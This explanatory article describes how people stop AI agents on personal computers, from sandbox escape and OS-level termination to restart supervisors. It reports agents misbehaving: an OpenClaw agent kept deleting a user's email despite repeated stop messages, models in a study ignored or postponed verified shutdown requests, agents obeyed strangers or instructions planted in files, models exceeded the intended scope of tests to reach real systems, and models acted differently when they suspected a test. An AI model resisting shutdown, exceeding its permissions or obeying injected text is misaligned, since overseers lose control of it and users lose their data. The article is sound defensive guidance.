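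Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's general behavioural audits, which are separate from the sandbox tests, reviewers found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, and it makes the 3.1% figure harder to interpret. The difference between 3.1% and 39% is large enough that the newer model probably did improve, but part of the difference could be because the model is more cautious when it thinks it is being observed.

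### Stopping from a lower layer

After an agent escapes its sandbox, ending the sandbox no longer ends everything the agent started. Perez makes the general point that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. On a personal computer, it can still be running in the layer beneath the sandbox.

Suppose a coding agent runs in a container on a Linux laptop, and a flaw lets one of its programs escape to the host. When the user stops the container, the container's process list is empty, but the escaped program is still running under whatever account it obtained. If that is an ordinary account, the host's kernel can still list the program and end it. If the program has gained administrator control, it may be able to change the host's process list or restart itself.

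The stop therefore has to come from a layer that the escaped program cannot alter, which is Anderson's first requirement applied to stopping.

| What failed | Where escaped code may run | Where to stop it from |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox around a browser or shell tool | Under the user's account, among the user's other programs | The operating system, by ending the agent's processes or the whole session |
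| A container's boundary, with the kernel intact | On the host, or in other containers | The host's operating system, covering the container engine and all its containers |
| The kernel | Anywhere on that system, possibly missing from its process list | The hypervisor, if the system is a virtual machine; otherwise the power supply |
| The hypervisor | On the host computer | The host's operating system, if the code has only an ordinary account there; otherwise the power supply |

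A stop at a lower layer ends more of the user's own work. Stopping a container interrupts one project, while signing out closes every open document, so people will be tempted to try the smallest stop first. That is reasonable when the agent has only misread a request, but risky after a suspected escape, because the user rarely knows which layer failed and too small a stop leaves the escaped program running.

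Nesting one boundary inside another makes this easier. Anthropic's researchers did this in Siren, running the weakened sandboxes inside a hardened outer one, according to 杨. On a personal computer, a container inside a virtual machine has the same structure. If the agent escapes from the container, the user can switch off the virtual machine and keep working on the host. Docker Desktop on Windows and macOS already works this way, but the virtual machine did not always protect the user's files from its 2025 flaw. In some set-ups the engine could open those files, so a container that reached the engine did not have to break out of the virtual machine.

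Stopping an agent, even from the right layer, doesn't invalidate its tokens, so the user still has to revoke the keys they gave it. If the program escaped the sandbox, the user also has to revoke any key it could have read outside.

### When the agent already has the access

Many practitioners would say that the attention to escapes is misplaced. They argue that an agent on a personal device rarely needs to break out of its sandbox to do damage, because the user has already given it the necessary files, network access and accounts. Understanding Data's glossary entry *sandbox escape* takes this view and lists ordinary causes such as a shared folder containing far more than the project, an access key stored inside the sandbox, and unrestricted network access. It gives no counts, but other evidence suggests the same.

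Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In the tests, which an evaluation partner had built, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection live, so there was no network boundary for the agents to break. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. A later search of about 481 million found no others of similar or worse severity.

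In another test, the UK AI Security Institute intentionally provided internet access. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

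Both examples come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so their rates do not apply to an agent that sorts email. But broad access is normal in everyday work too. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. They expect failures to become less likely as models and safeguards improve, while the damage a single failure could do grows with the access.

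The practitioners are probably right that agents misuse access they were given more often than they break out of a sandbox, because breaking a sound sandbox takes a flaw and the skill to exploit it, while misusing a shared folder takes only one bad decision. Nobody appears to have published a count of failures on personal devices that separates the two, so this is a judgement. For most users, sharing fewer folders and issuing tokens with fewer permissions will prevent more harm than adding a second layer of isolation.

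A failure is easier to stop, at least on the device, when the agent hasn't escaped its sandbox. If an email agent starts deleting the wrong messages, all its programs are still inside the sandbox, so the user can end them together, then cancel the agent's access token and recover the messages.

Some permissions that a user grants can have the same effect on a stop as a sandbox escape. If the user lets a container control the container engine, which some development tools require, the agent can start other containers that keep running after the first one stops. A shared project folder can cause a similar problem later. If the agent changes a build script there and the user runs it from the main account a day after stopping the agent, the script runs without any of the agent's restrictions. Neither case involves a software flaw, so a security update won't fix it. The user has to refuse access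 to the container engine and review the files in a shared folder before running anything from it.

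## Choosing a stop that does not depend on the agent

Even when one boundary contains everything the agent started, the user still has to get an order to whatever will end it. The order can be a message asking the model to stop, a stop control in the harness, or a command to the operating system. These look much alike to a user in a hurry, and in February 2026 an AI researcher at Meta lost some of her email because of the difference between them.

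### From the finger to the halt

Suppose an agent on a desktop computer is deleting the wrong files while its user sits in another room with the agent's chat open on a phone.

If the user types "wrong folder, please leave those alone", the message travels through the messaging company's servers to the harness, which has to hold it until it can next prompt the model. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the model has requested several calls in sequence, the harness skips those that have not started, but calls that it launched together all run to the end. The harness then adds the message to the next prompt. The agent stops only if the model, which may run on another company's servers, treats the message as an order and replies without requesting another tool call.

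With a stop control, the user presses a button or sends an exact command, and the harness cancels the run without relying on the model. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that work when sent as the whole message, such as "stop" or "abort". Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a similar design, where a few exact words after an exclamation mark run a fixed action instead of a normal turn. According to Agent Client Protocol's *session close stabilized* (2026), programs that connect to agents through the protocol can also send a standard request to cancel a session's work, if the agent supports it.

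However, the harness can cancel only the work it controls. According to OpenClaw's instructions, the user should ask the agent to end background processes, so stopping them depends on the model again.

For the third route, the user goes to the computer, opens the system's process list and ends the agent's process. The kernel does the stopping, and on macOS and Linux it uses a signal that the process cannot block. The user needs permission to end the process and has to pick the correct one.

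| What must work | Message to the model | Stop control in the harness | Command to the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, messaging service and internet | Yes, from another room | Yes, from another room | No, at the computer |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | No |
| A gap between tool calls | Yes | No | No |
| Model, and its provider's servers if it runs remotely | Yes | No | No |
| Model's compliance | Yes | No | No |
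| Exact wording | No | Yes, for typed commands | No |
| User's choice of process | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a toy inbox before she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (posts of 23 February, quoted in Willison, 2026).

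The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit into the model's prompt, usually by summarising the older part. The agent then began deleting emails. According to Yue, the instruction to wait had been lost during compaction.

Willison also describes a screenshot Yue posted, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". When another user asked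 whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake.

Retellings have added details to this account. Yue's quoted posts give no count of deleted messages, but IBTimes UK reports thousands, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives hundreds. Samer, in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, adds a live stream that Yue did not mention and says that the agent deleted everything, although one command in Yue's screenshot was meant to spare a list of messages and anything newer than 15 February. IBTimes UK also says that OpenClaw works by gaining root access, apparently taking literally Elon Musk's joke about people giving OpenClaw "root access to their entire life". An agent can delete email without root access if it has a token for the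 mailbox.

Her own explanation, compaction, is plausible but also unconfirmed. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that no session logs, full transcript or analysis by OpenClaw's developers is public, so outsiders cannot check it.

OpenClaw's code suggests that Yue's messages may not have reached the model in time, although many headlines said the agent ignored her. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the incident, the harness recognised the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Each had to be the whole message, so the harness treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary text. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a document from a project derived from OpenClaw, preserves a January description of the queue, which by default held new messages until the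 current run ended. If Yue had that default, the model never saw her messages while it was deleting, and the single word "stop" might have worked. Her version and settings are not public, so this remains an inference.

OpenClaw changed its stop handling within days. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24 added more stop phrases, accepted punctuation after them and recognised stop words in other languages. The list now includes all three of Yue's stop messages, word for word. The notes do not mention her, but this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

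Other messages now go by default to the model at its next opportunity during the run. But the list still requires an exact match, so "stop deleting my email" counts as an ordinary message. The published list also no longer includes "wait", one of the original six. Users who don't want to memorise phrases can set OpenClaw's queue to "interrupt", so that any new message aborts the current run, although the agent then starts a new run to deal with that message.

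Even a successful stop command leaves the gateway running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a default "heartbeat" that starts a new turn every 30 minutes for the agent to check for work. Yue's method also stopped the heartbeat, at least until something restarted the gateway.

### Whether models obey a stop request

Even if a message reaches the model, the model may not comply. In controlled tests by Schlatter and colleagues (paper revised January 2026), some models interfered with a shutdown.

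In a newer study, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured whether models simply comply with a request to stop. They cut off recordings of agents at work at chosen points, inserted the request and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six wordings of the request across programming tasks, command-line tasks and real developers' sessions. Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could have the harness check that it came from the trusted operator.

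Most models nearly always stopped when asked. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on the programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The sessions are the closest to a user typing into a chat, because there the request arrived as the user's next message. In those sessions, the plainest wording, "Stop now, please", failed most often, in 2.7% of cases overall and 18.2% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that people can run on their own hardware.

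Checking the signature did not ensure that the agent stopped. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a separate test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work had not been submitted.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two sets of benchmark tasks without signatures. In a further test they hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where obeying it would be the mistake. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

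| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

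A model that readily obeys its user also tends to obey a stranger's text in a file if it can't check who sent it. The tests with planted requests may overstate how often this happens, because the requests were all worded as if they came from a human overseer, and models obeyed that wording most often in the unsigned runs. The samples are also small. But Fable 5's jump from 0% to 23% shows how much a model's compliance can depend on the harness around it.

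Silence is the worst part of a failed stop for someone watching from a phone. In 77% of the failures across the unsigned runs, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for more time.

The experiment tested only the model's next response. It blocked task commands, so a model's choice to stop did not end any process. It also could not detect an agent that had acted earlier to prevent a stop request from reaching it. Several of the seven models now have newer versions. A 1% failure rate is acceptable for misreading a request about a spreadsheet, because the user can ask again, but it is too high for a stop that has to work the first time. In that case, the user should stop the agent directly through the operating system.

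### Pause, orderly end and immediate end

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine's moving parts lose power immediately. In category 1, they keep power until the machine has brought itself to a halt, then lose it. In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

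| Stop | Nearest machine category | What happens to the agent | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 | Its processes stay in memory but do nothing until somebody resumes them | The user is unsure and wants to look first |
| Orderly end | 1 | It finishes or abandons the current step, saves its state and exits | It is writing a file and doing no harm |
| Immediate end | 0 | The kernel ends its processes with no chance to clean up | It is deleting, sending or spending, or an attacker may control it |

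The operating system can pause an agent or end it immediately without the agent's cooperation. Pausing keeps the evidence in memory and lets the user resume the work if the alarm was false. But a paused agent also keeps its open connections and tokens, and pausing only the harness does not pause any scripts it started.

When an agent is partway through saving a file, such as a large spreadsheet, an orderly end is better because a few more seconds may keep the file from being damaged. An orderly end is also better for OpenClaw's gateway, which has its own stop command. All Things How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* warns that ending the gateway carelessly can leave orphaned sub-agents and lose incoming requests waiting in a queue. An orderly end should have a time limit, after which the operating system ends the process anyway, because otherwise the stop depends on the program's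 cooperation.

The choice between the two can be put as a rough inequality. Let d be the damage the agent does per second, t the extra seconds that an orderly end takes, and c the cost of repairing whatever an immediate end leaves half done. The immediate end is better when

d × t > c

If an agent is deleting ten files a second and needs five seconds to shut down properly, letting it do so means losing fifty more files to save perhaps one from damage. Yue was right to kill everything, even at the risk of leaving OpenClaw in an untidy state. An orderly shutdown also lets the program run more of its own code before it exits, which is another drawback when an attacker may be in control.

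European law does not settle the question. The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the requirement does not define that state. The spreadsheet is safest if the agent halts just after the save, whereas a mailbox that is losing messages is safest if the agent halts at once.

### Reaching the computer from another room

Yue's phone could give the agent instructions but could not reach the operating system underneath it. Many remote controls for agents have the same gap. In the same week, Claude Code gained a feature that lets a phone send prompts to a session on the user's computer. Willison (2026) tried it the next day and at one point got a server error in reply to every prompt. When he restarted the program on the computer, existing sessions also returned obscure errors instead of indicating that they had ended. He expected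 quick repairs, and those faults may since have been fixed. But any remote control that runs through the harness can leave a user unable to tell whether the agent has stopped or only the connection has failed.

Desktop systems can accept a remote terminal or screen-sharing connection through a service that is separate from the agent's harness, so the user can end the agent's processes from a phone even if the harness has frozen. The computer has to be awake and connected, and the user has to set up the service and test it beforehand. This works best when the agent runs under a standard account and the user logs in as an administrator, because the agent then can't switch off the service or use the login. The service also gives other people a new way into the computer, but restricting it to a private network reduces that risk.

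A plug that the user can switch off remotely is a crude last resort for a desktop computer without a battery. It is a category 0 stop for everything on the computer, so the user loses any unsaved work.

### Who may give the order

A stop command that anyone can send is easy to misuse, as is an agent that takes orders from anyone. Shapira's team gave twenty researchers two weeks to interact with OpenClaw agents, and to try to break them, through the messaging service Discord and by email. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner with administrative control. In some of the eleven resulting case studies, agents followed instructions from people who did not own them, and in one, an agent obeyed a stranger posing as its owner. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may be harder to fool. But a model that receives only a name in a chat has little evidence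 of who is writing, and Shapira and colleagues insist that a displayed identity is not verified authority.

The harness can check who sent a message better than the model can, because it can compare the sender's account with a list before the model reads anything. By default, OpenClaw requires the user to approve unknown senders before they can use direct messages, and its stop commands work only for authorised people. In shared conversations, however, unless the user changes a setting, a message from another admitted participant can redirect a run that keeps the permissions of the person who started it. The documentation gives an example in which Bob can influence actions that only Alice has permission to take. Anyone who puts an agent into a family or office group chat should probably change that setting.

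The rules for stopping an agent can be looser than the rules for starting one. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some time, while a refused one can mean losing a mailbox, so it makes sense to let everyone in a household stop an agent but only its owner resume it. Escalators work roughly this way, with a stop button that anyone nearby can press. Perez notes that a needless press can injure riders, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a photo library could likewise leave a mess. People also have to know that they may press the button. At a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. A household that shares a computer with an agent should agree beforehand who will stop it and how.

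Text that the agent finds in a file or on a web page should never count as a stop command, or any website could switch the agent off. The operating system avoids this problem by checking which account sent the request rather than how it is worded. In general, only the same account or an administrator can end a process. This check gives little protection if the agent runs under the user's own account, because any other program running under that account can end it.

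## Ending every process and preventing a restart

Summer Yue stopped her agent by killing every process on the computer. That leaves little doubt that the agent has stopped, but it also closes every other program. Ending only the agent takes more care, because a kernel normally ends one process at a time and the user has to find the agent's other processes. Many agents also come with a schedule or a supervisor program that restarts them.

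### Asking a program to end, and forcing it

Linux and macOS end programs with signals, numbered messages that the kernel delivers to a process. According to Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, a program can choose how to respond to most signals. When a program receives SIGTERM, a request to terminate, it can run its own routine, such as one that saves a file and closes connections, or it can ignore the request. If its developers specified no response, the process ends. SIGINT, which a terminal sends when the user presses Ctrl-C, works the same way.

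A program cannot catch, block or ignore the signals SIGKILL and SIGSTOP. SIGKILL ends the process, while SIGSTOP pauses it until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it.

Repeating a SIGTERM request rarely helps. Standard signals do not queue, so if a process is blocking SIGTERM, five requests count as one. If a program ignores SIGTERM, the programs it starts will ignore it too unless they change the setting. A harness that ignores SIGTERM could therefore leave a whole process tree that ignores it.

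On macOS, the built-in process list, Activity Monitor, can stop a process with either Quit or Force Quit. Apple's *Quit an app or process in Activity Monitor on Mac* explains that Quit ends a process when it is safe to do so, but not if that could lose data or interfere with another app. Force Quit ends the process immediately, and open files may lose data. An agent that is changing files might therefore not end after Quit.

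Windows has no close equivalent to these signals. A program in a terminal window can receive a Ctrl-C notice, which makes it exit by default. The TerminateProcess function forces a process to end. Microsoft's *TerminateProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)* states that a process cannot prevent its own termination, and Microsoft's *Terminating a Process* adds that the process gets no chance to run any more code.

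A well-written agent harness ends its own child processes when it exits normally, but a forced stop skips that cleanup. A forced stop, which the harness cannot block, is therefore the most likely to leave orphaned processes running.

### When a forced end is slow

A program cannot refuse a forced termination, but it can take time to exit. On Windows, TerminateProcess starts the termination and returns immediately, but the process cannot exit until its outstanding reads and writes have finished or Windows has cancelled them. A developer blog post by Microsoft (2012) describes a customer whose program had to wait up to half a second between ending a process and deleting a file. The customer asked whether this was a bug, and it was not. Sometimes the delay comes from a stuck device driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware.

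Linux has a similar limit. The kernel acts on a signal when the process returns from the kernel's code to its own. A process waiting inside the kernel for a failing disk or an unreachable network drive may not return for a long time. During one type of wait, called uninterruptible sleep, even SIGKILL can't end the process until the wait is over. The process runs none of its own instructions in the meantime, so it can't start anything new. If the wait never ends, restarting the computer is usually the only way to end the process.

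Some processes stay in the list after they end, which is harmless. Linux and macOS keep an entry, called a zombie, until the parent process collects its exit status. A zombie runs no code, and sending it more signals does nothing. Windows also keeps its internal record of an ended process while another program holds a reference to it.

### One agent, four processes

Suppose a harness has the process number 410. It starts a shell, number 411, to run a command. The shell starts a download, 412, and a small web server, 413, to run in the background while the agent tests a page.

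Linux and macOS also sort processes into process groups, so one Ctrl-C can signal several at once. A child starts in its parent's group but can move to a new one. Servers often do this to keep running after the terminal closes. Here the harness, the shell and the download share group 410, and the server has moved to group 413.

| Process | Process group | After ending the harness alone | After ending group 410 | After ending the control group or job object |
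|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410, harness | 410 | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| 411, shell | 410 | Running, as an orphan | Ended | Ended |
| 412, download | 410 | Running | Ended | Ended |
| 413, server | 413 | Running | Running | Ended |

When the user ends only the harness, the kernel gives the orphaned shell a new parent, usually process 1, the first program the system starts. The shell and its two children keep running. Windows doesn't assign a new parent, but ending a process there doesn't end its children either.

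Some orphans end by themselves. If a program tries to send output to a harness that no longer exists, Linux sends the program a SIGPIPE signal, which ends it by default. A download that writes only to a file continues, because it never sends output to the harness. Someone who has ended a harness before and found no orphans may just have been lucky with the commands it was running.

One signal to process group 410 ends three of the four processes. The server keeps running because it has left the group, even though the agent started it.

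Task Manager on Windows can also end a "process tree". It finds the children from the records of which process started which. This works while the shell is still running. If the shell has already exited, nothing connects 413 to 410, and the server survives again.

### Control groups and job objects

The control groups that limit a container's memory and processor time can also be used to end every process inside it. A new process joins its parent's control group and stays there even if it changes its process group, so the server is still a member. According to *Control Group v2* in the Linux kernel documentation, writing 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups beneath it.

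Using cgroup.kill is more reliable than working through a list by hand. While the user is ending process 411, the shell might start process 414, which was not on the list. The kernel also reuses process numbers, so a number copied down a minute ago may now belong to a different program. According to Christian Brauner, who proposed cgroup.kill in 2021, the kernel marks the group before it starts killing. If a process creates a child during the operation, the kernel finds the mark and kills the child with SIGKILL before it can run any code of its own. The kernel also stops processes from moving between groups until it has finished.

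Afterwards, the user or a management program can read the "populated" value, which is 0 only when no live process remains in the group or its subgroups. This is a far better check than looking for familiar names in a process list.

The user can also pause the whole agent by freezing its control group. This pauses every process in the group, including scripts that would keep running if only the harness were paused. The freeze may take a moment, and a separate value changes to 1 when it is complete. SIGKILL still works on frozen processes, so the user can freeze the agent first and decide afterwards whether to kill it.

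Few people will want to edit these files themselves. On most Linux distributions, systemd manages background services and gives each one its own control group. When the user stops a service, systemd normally sends SIGTERM to the whole group, waits up to 90 seconds, and sends SIGKILL to any processes that remain. Running an agent as a systemd service is therefore an easy way to let it shut down cleanly and to force it to stop if it doesn't.

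The agent must not be able to leave its control group. Any program with write access to the right control-group files can move a process to another group, so the agent's account should not have that access. Running the agent under a separate account or in a properly configured container normally prevents such access.

On Windows, job objects serve a similar purpose. Microsoft's *Job Objects* says that nothing can remove a process from a job, and that the process's children join the job by default. Microsoft's *TerminateJobObject function (jobapi2.h)* says that terminating a job ends all its processes, including those in jobs nested inside it, and that none of them can postpone or handle the termination.

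A process that a program starts can end up outside the job in two documented cases. The program that creates the job can allow children to break away from it, which some software needs but an agent's job should not permit. Processes started through a Windows management service, instead of directly, also do not join the job, so the agent's account should have no more access to such services than its task requires.

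A developer can set a job object to end all its processes when the last reference to the job closes. If the harness (process 410) holds the only reference, then processes 411, 412 and 413 end when it does, even if it crashes or the user forces it to quit. In the table above, the user would then need to do only what the third column describes to get the result in the last column. Users cannot turn this option on in Windows' settings, so they depend on the agent's developer to have done it.

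Neither mechanism covers work that the agent has handed to a program outside the group. If the agent adds an entry for a program to the system's scheduler, the scheduler will start that program in the scheduler's own group or a new one.

### What macOS offers instead

macOS has neither control groups nor job objects. The programming blog jmmv.dev (2019) looked for a way to wait until every process in a group had ended. Linux had features that helped to keep track of such processes, but macOS did not. The only method left was to search the whole process table repeatedly for members of the group. That was seven years ago, so a programmer should check the current system before relying on it.

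macOS does clean up after background jobs to some extent. A program called launchd starts and supervises them, and Apple's manual page *launchd.plist(5)* tells developers that their jobs should respond to SIGTERM by quickly winding up any outstanding work. A change to the manual from Mac OS Forge's *[launchd-changes] [23406] trunk/launchd/src* (2007) describes what happens to the rest. When a job ends, launchd kills any remaining processes in the job's process group, unless the developer has turned this off. If launchd had started the harness in the example, ending 410 would also end the shell and the download. The server would survive because it is in group 413.

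To be sure of stopping the server, a Mac user needs a boundary set up in advance, such as a separate account or a virtual machine. Without one, the user can sign out or look through Activity Monitor, which can group processes by parent. The server will appear under the shell if the shell is still running, and otherwise probably under launchd, among many unrelated programs.

### How three coding agents stop their own tasks

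Harnesses have their own stop commands for background tasks, but Li and colleagues found that these do not always end the actual process. Each result below was the same in all five scripted runs.

| Product and version | What its stop command did | What happened to the process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | Reported success and removed the task from its list | Kept running, with process 1 as its new parent |
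| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session | Ended, and nothing else did |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | It had no stop command, only a list of tasks | Kept running |

Li and colleagues trace the problem to what a task's number refers to. In the example above, the harness might record the shell, 411, as "the task", although the server, 413, does the work. If the harness ends 411 and deletes the entry, the server keeps running even though the harness no longer lists the task. Gemini CLI's numbers also referred to a surrounding shell. A user who passed such a number to the operating system could end the shell but leave the program inside it running.

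Codex CLI did best, but Ctrl-C only requests that a program stop. The task in the experiment stopped on request, so the result does not show what Codex CLI would do about a program that does not, which would have to be forced to end. In the same study, Claude Code and Gemini CLI left background processes running, whereas Codex CLI cleaned up its own.

A stop command's failure to end the process is an ordinary software bug that vendors can fix. The researchers recommend making the task's number cover the process and all its descendants. Newer versions may still have the bug, so they need to be tested.

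### What brings an agent back

If the agent answers a message a few seconds after the user ends all four processes, a supervisor has probably restarted it. The kernel notifies a parent process when one of its children ends, and a supervisor responds by starting a replacement. The new harness might have process ID 520, so someone who checks only that 410 has gone will wrongly conclude that the stop worked.

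The supervisor behind OpenClaw's gateway is designed to restart it after a crash. This suits an assistant that people expect to answer at any hour, but the supervisor may also restart the gateway after a user kills its process. The user should stop the service through the program that manages it, and disable it so that it doesn't return at the next start.

Each operating system keeps its own lists of what to start and when:

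| What starts the agent | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user signs in | The desktop's autostart list; systemd user services | Login items; launchd agents | Startup apps |
| A background service starts or fails | systemd | launchd | Services |
| A set time arrives | cron; systemd timers | launchd; cron | Task Scheduler |

A program can be on one of these lists without appearing in the process list. For instance, launchd can wait for a certain event before starting a job. macOS and Windows can also reopen the apps that were running before a restart. Container engines have their own restart rules. Under Docker's "always" policy, a container that the user stopped by hand starts again the next time the engine starts.

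Many harnesses keep their own schedules, which the operating system's lists do not show. OpenClaw's control panel, for example, has a page for scheduled jobs, visible in a screenshot Willison published. Willison also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, which run only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. Cowork runs a missed task automatically when the computer wakes or the app opens.

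That behaviour is convenient for a weekly report, but it means that a user who closed the app to prevent a task may start the task by reopening the app to delete it. Disconnecting from the internet first should help because the harness then can't reach its model, although the app may not allow schedule changes while it is offline.

Li and colleagues found no single list in these agents that covers background tasks, schedules and programs that watch for changes, and no single command that shuts them all down. The user has to check for each kind separately.

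### What a resumed session restores

Resuming a saved session is a less worrying way for an agent to return, since the user does it deliberately. It restores the conversation and, in Claude Code, a scheduled task. The task did not run within 200 seconds in the non-interactive test by Li and colleagues, but it might run in normal use. None of the three coding agents restored the permission mode, so an agent that had permission to act without asking returned without it.

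Resuming a session does not by itself restore the agent's earlier permissions, though it restores the rest of the session. The user can still restore those permissions by mistake, for example by starting the program with the same options as before.

The conversation is a bigger worry, because all three programs loaded the saved session without checking whether anybody had altered it. When the researchers added a record in the right format, each program presented it to the model as a message from the user in eight of eight runs. The programs ignored records in the wrong format. In their most permissive mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also change their own saved sessions. If an agent has followed a hidden instruction, its saved session may therefore contain an instruction to do the same again.

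Long-term notes can have a similar effect even if no session is resumed. At the start of every session, all three agents read certain memory files, which they can also write to, and treat the contents as instructions. A note saved for one project affects that project, while a note in the user's general file loads in every project. Deleting a note does not remove every copy, because its text also remains in the record of the session in which the agent wrote it.

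A resumed session might also repeat the step that the stop interrupted. For example, if the agent had sent an email but had not yet recorded the result, it might send the email again. Li and colleagues point out that agents offer no protection against repeating such an action.

Resuming the session after an ordinary misunderstanding is usually fine if the user first tells the agent what went wrong. After a suspected attack, it is safer to keep a copy of the old session as evidence, check the memory files, and start a new session with a fresh description of the task.

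### The order of work

The restart has to go first, because otherwise the user may end the same agent over and over. The full sequence has five steps:

1. **Disable the restart.** Turn off the agent's service, login item and scheduled jobs, and delete or pause any schedule inside the harness.
2. **End the processes.** Use the largest group available, such as the control group, the job object or the agent's account. Ask first if there is time, then force the rest.
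3. **Check the process list.** Look for anything that belongs to the agent, wait a minute, and look again.
4. **Restart the device.** This ends any process that the user missed and shows whether something still starts the agent.
5. **Check again.** Do this after signing in, and once more after the next time at which a scheduled job would have run.

Disabling the restart first is a problem when an agent is deleting files, because finding the right settings can take minutes. Pausing the agent gives the user time to find them, and a supervisor that watches for ended processes won't replace a paused one. Some supervisors, however, also restart a program that stops sending regular status messages. The user can freeze the agent's control group on Linux, or send SIGSTOP to its processes on macOS, then disable the restart and force the processes to end. On Windows, the built-in Resource Monitor can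 suspend processes one at a time. If pausing isn't practical, the user should end the agent immediately, disable the restart, and then end any processes that have restarted.

Process names are a poor guide for the check in step 3, because an agent's tools are often common programs, such as a shell or Python, that the user may also be running. The process's owner is better evidence if the agent has its own account. The full command that started the process also helps, because it often includes the project's folder. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the newest process is the background one, since the agent's later commands are newer.

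Checking the running processes only once isn't enough either, because some supervisors wait several seconds before restarting a program, and some helper programs run too briefly to notice. In one test, even automatic sampling of the process table missed one of 15 short-lived helpers. A process that starts every half hour, like OpenClaw's regular check for work, can easily be absent when the user looks.

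If the agent comes back, the user can usually find the entry missed in step 1 by checking the agent's parent process. A harness whose parent is systemd or launchd came from a service or a scheduled job, and one whose parent is the container engine's helper program came from a container.

On Windows, the user should choose Restart rather than Shut down in step 4, because Restart loads everything from scratch. When Fast Startup is on, Windows saves the kernel's state to disk at shutdown and loads it again at the next start, so a stuck driver can remain stuck.

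When an agent makes a small mistake in a terminal window, most people only need to press Ctrl-C and briefly check the process list. The full sequence takes about ten minutes and is worth doing when the agent runs as a background service, has created schedules, or may have been following someone else's instructions.

### Sleep, shutdown and loss of power

A user who cannot find the right process, or doesn't trust the process list, can still stop the whole computer.

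| Last resort | What happens to the agent's processes | What remains on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | They pause, and continue when the computer wakes | Everything, including the agent's place in its task |
| Shutdown | The system asks programs to close, then ends them | Saved files, schedules and startup entries |
| Loss of power | They stop at once | The same, and possibly half-written files |

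Putting the computer to sleep only pauses an agent. It is quick, since closing a laptop's lid is often enough, and it gives the user time to read instructions on another device. But Windows and macOS can wake a computer for some scheduled work, and some laptops stay connected to the network while they sleep. A program can also keep the computer awake, as Microsoft's early preview of agent accounts did during a Copilot conversation. When the computer wakes, the agent continues where it stopped, and a task that Cowork skipped during sleep will start. Hibernation also only pauses the agent, but it saves memory to the disk and turns the power off.

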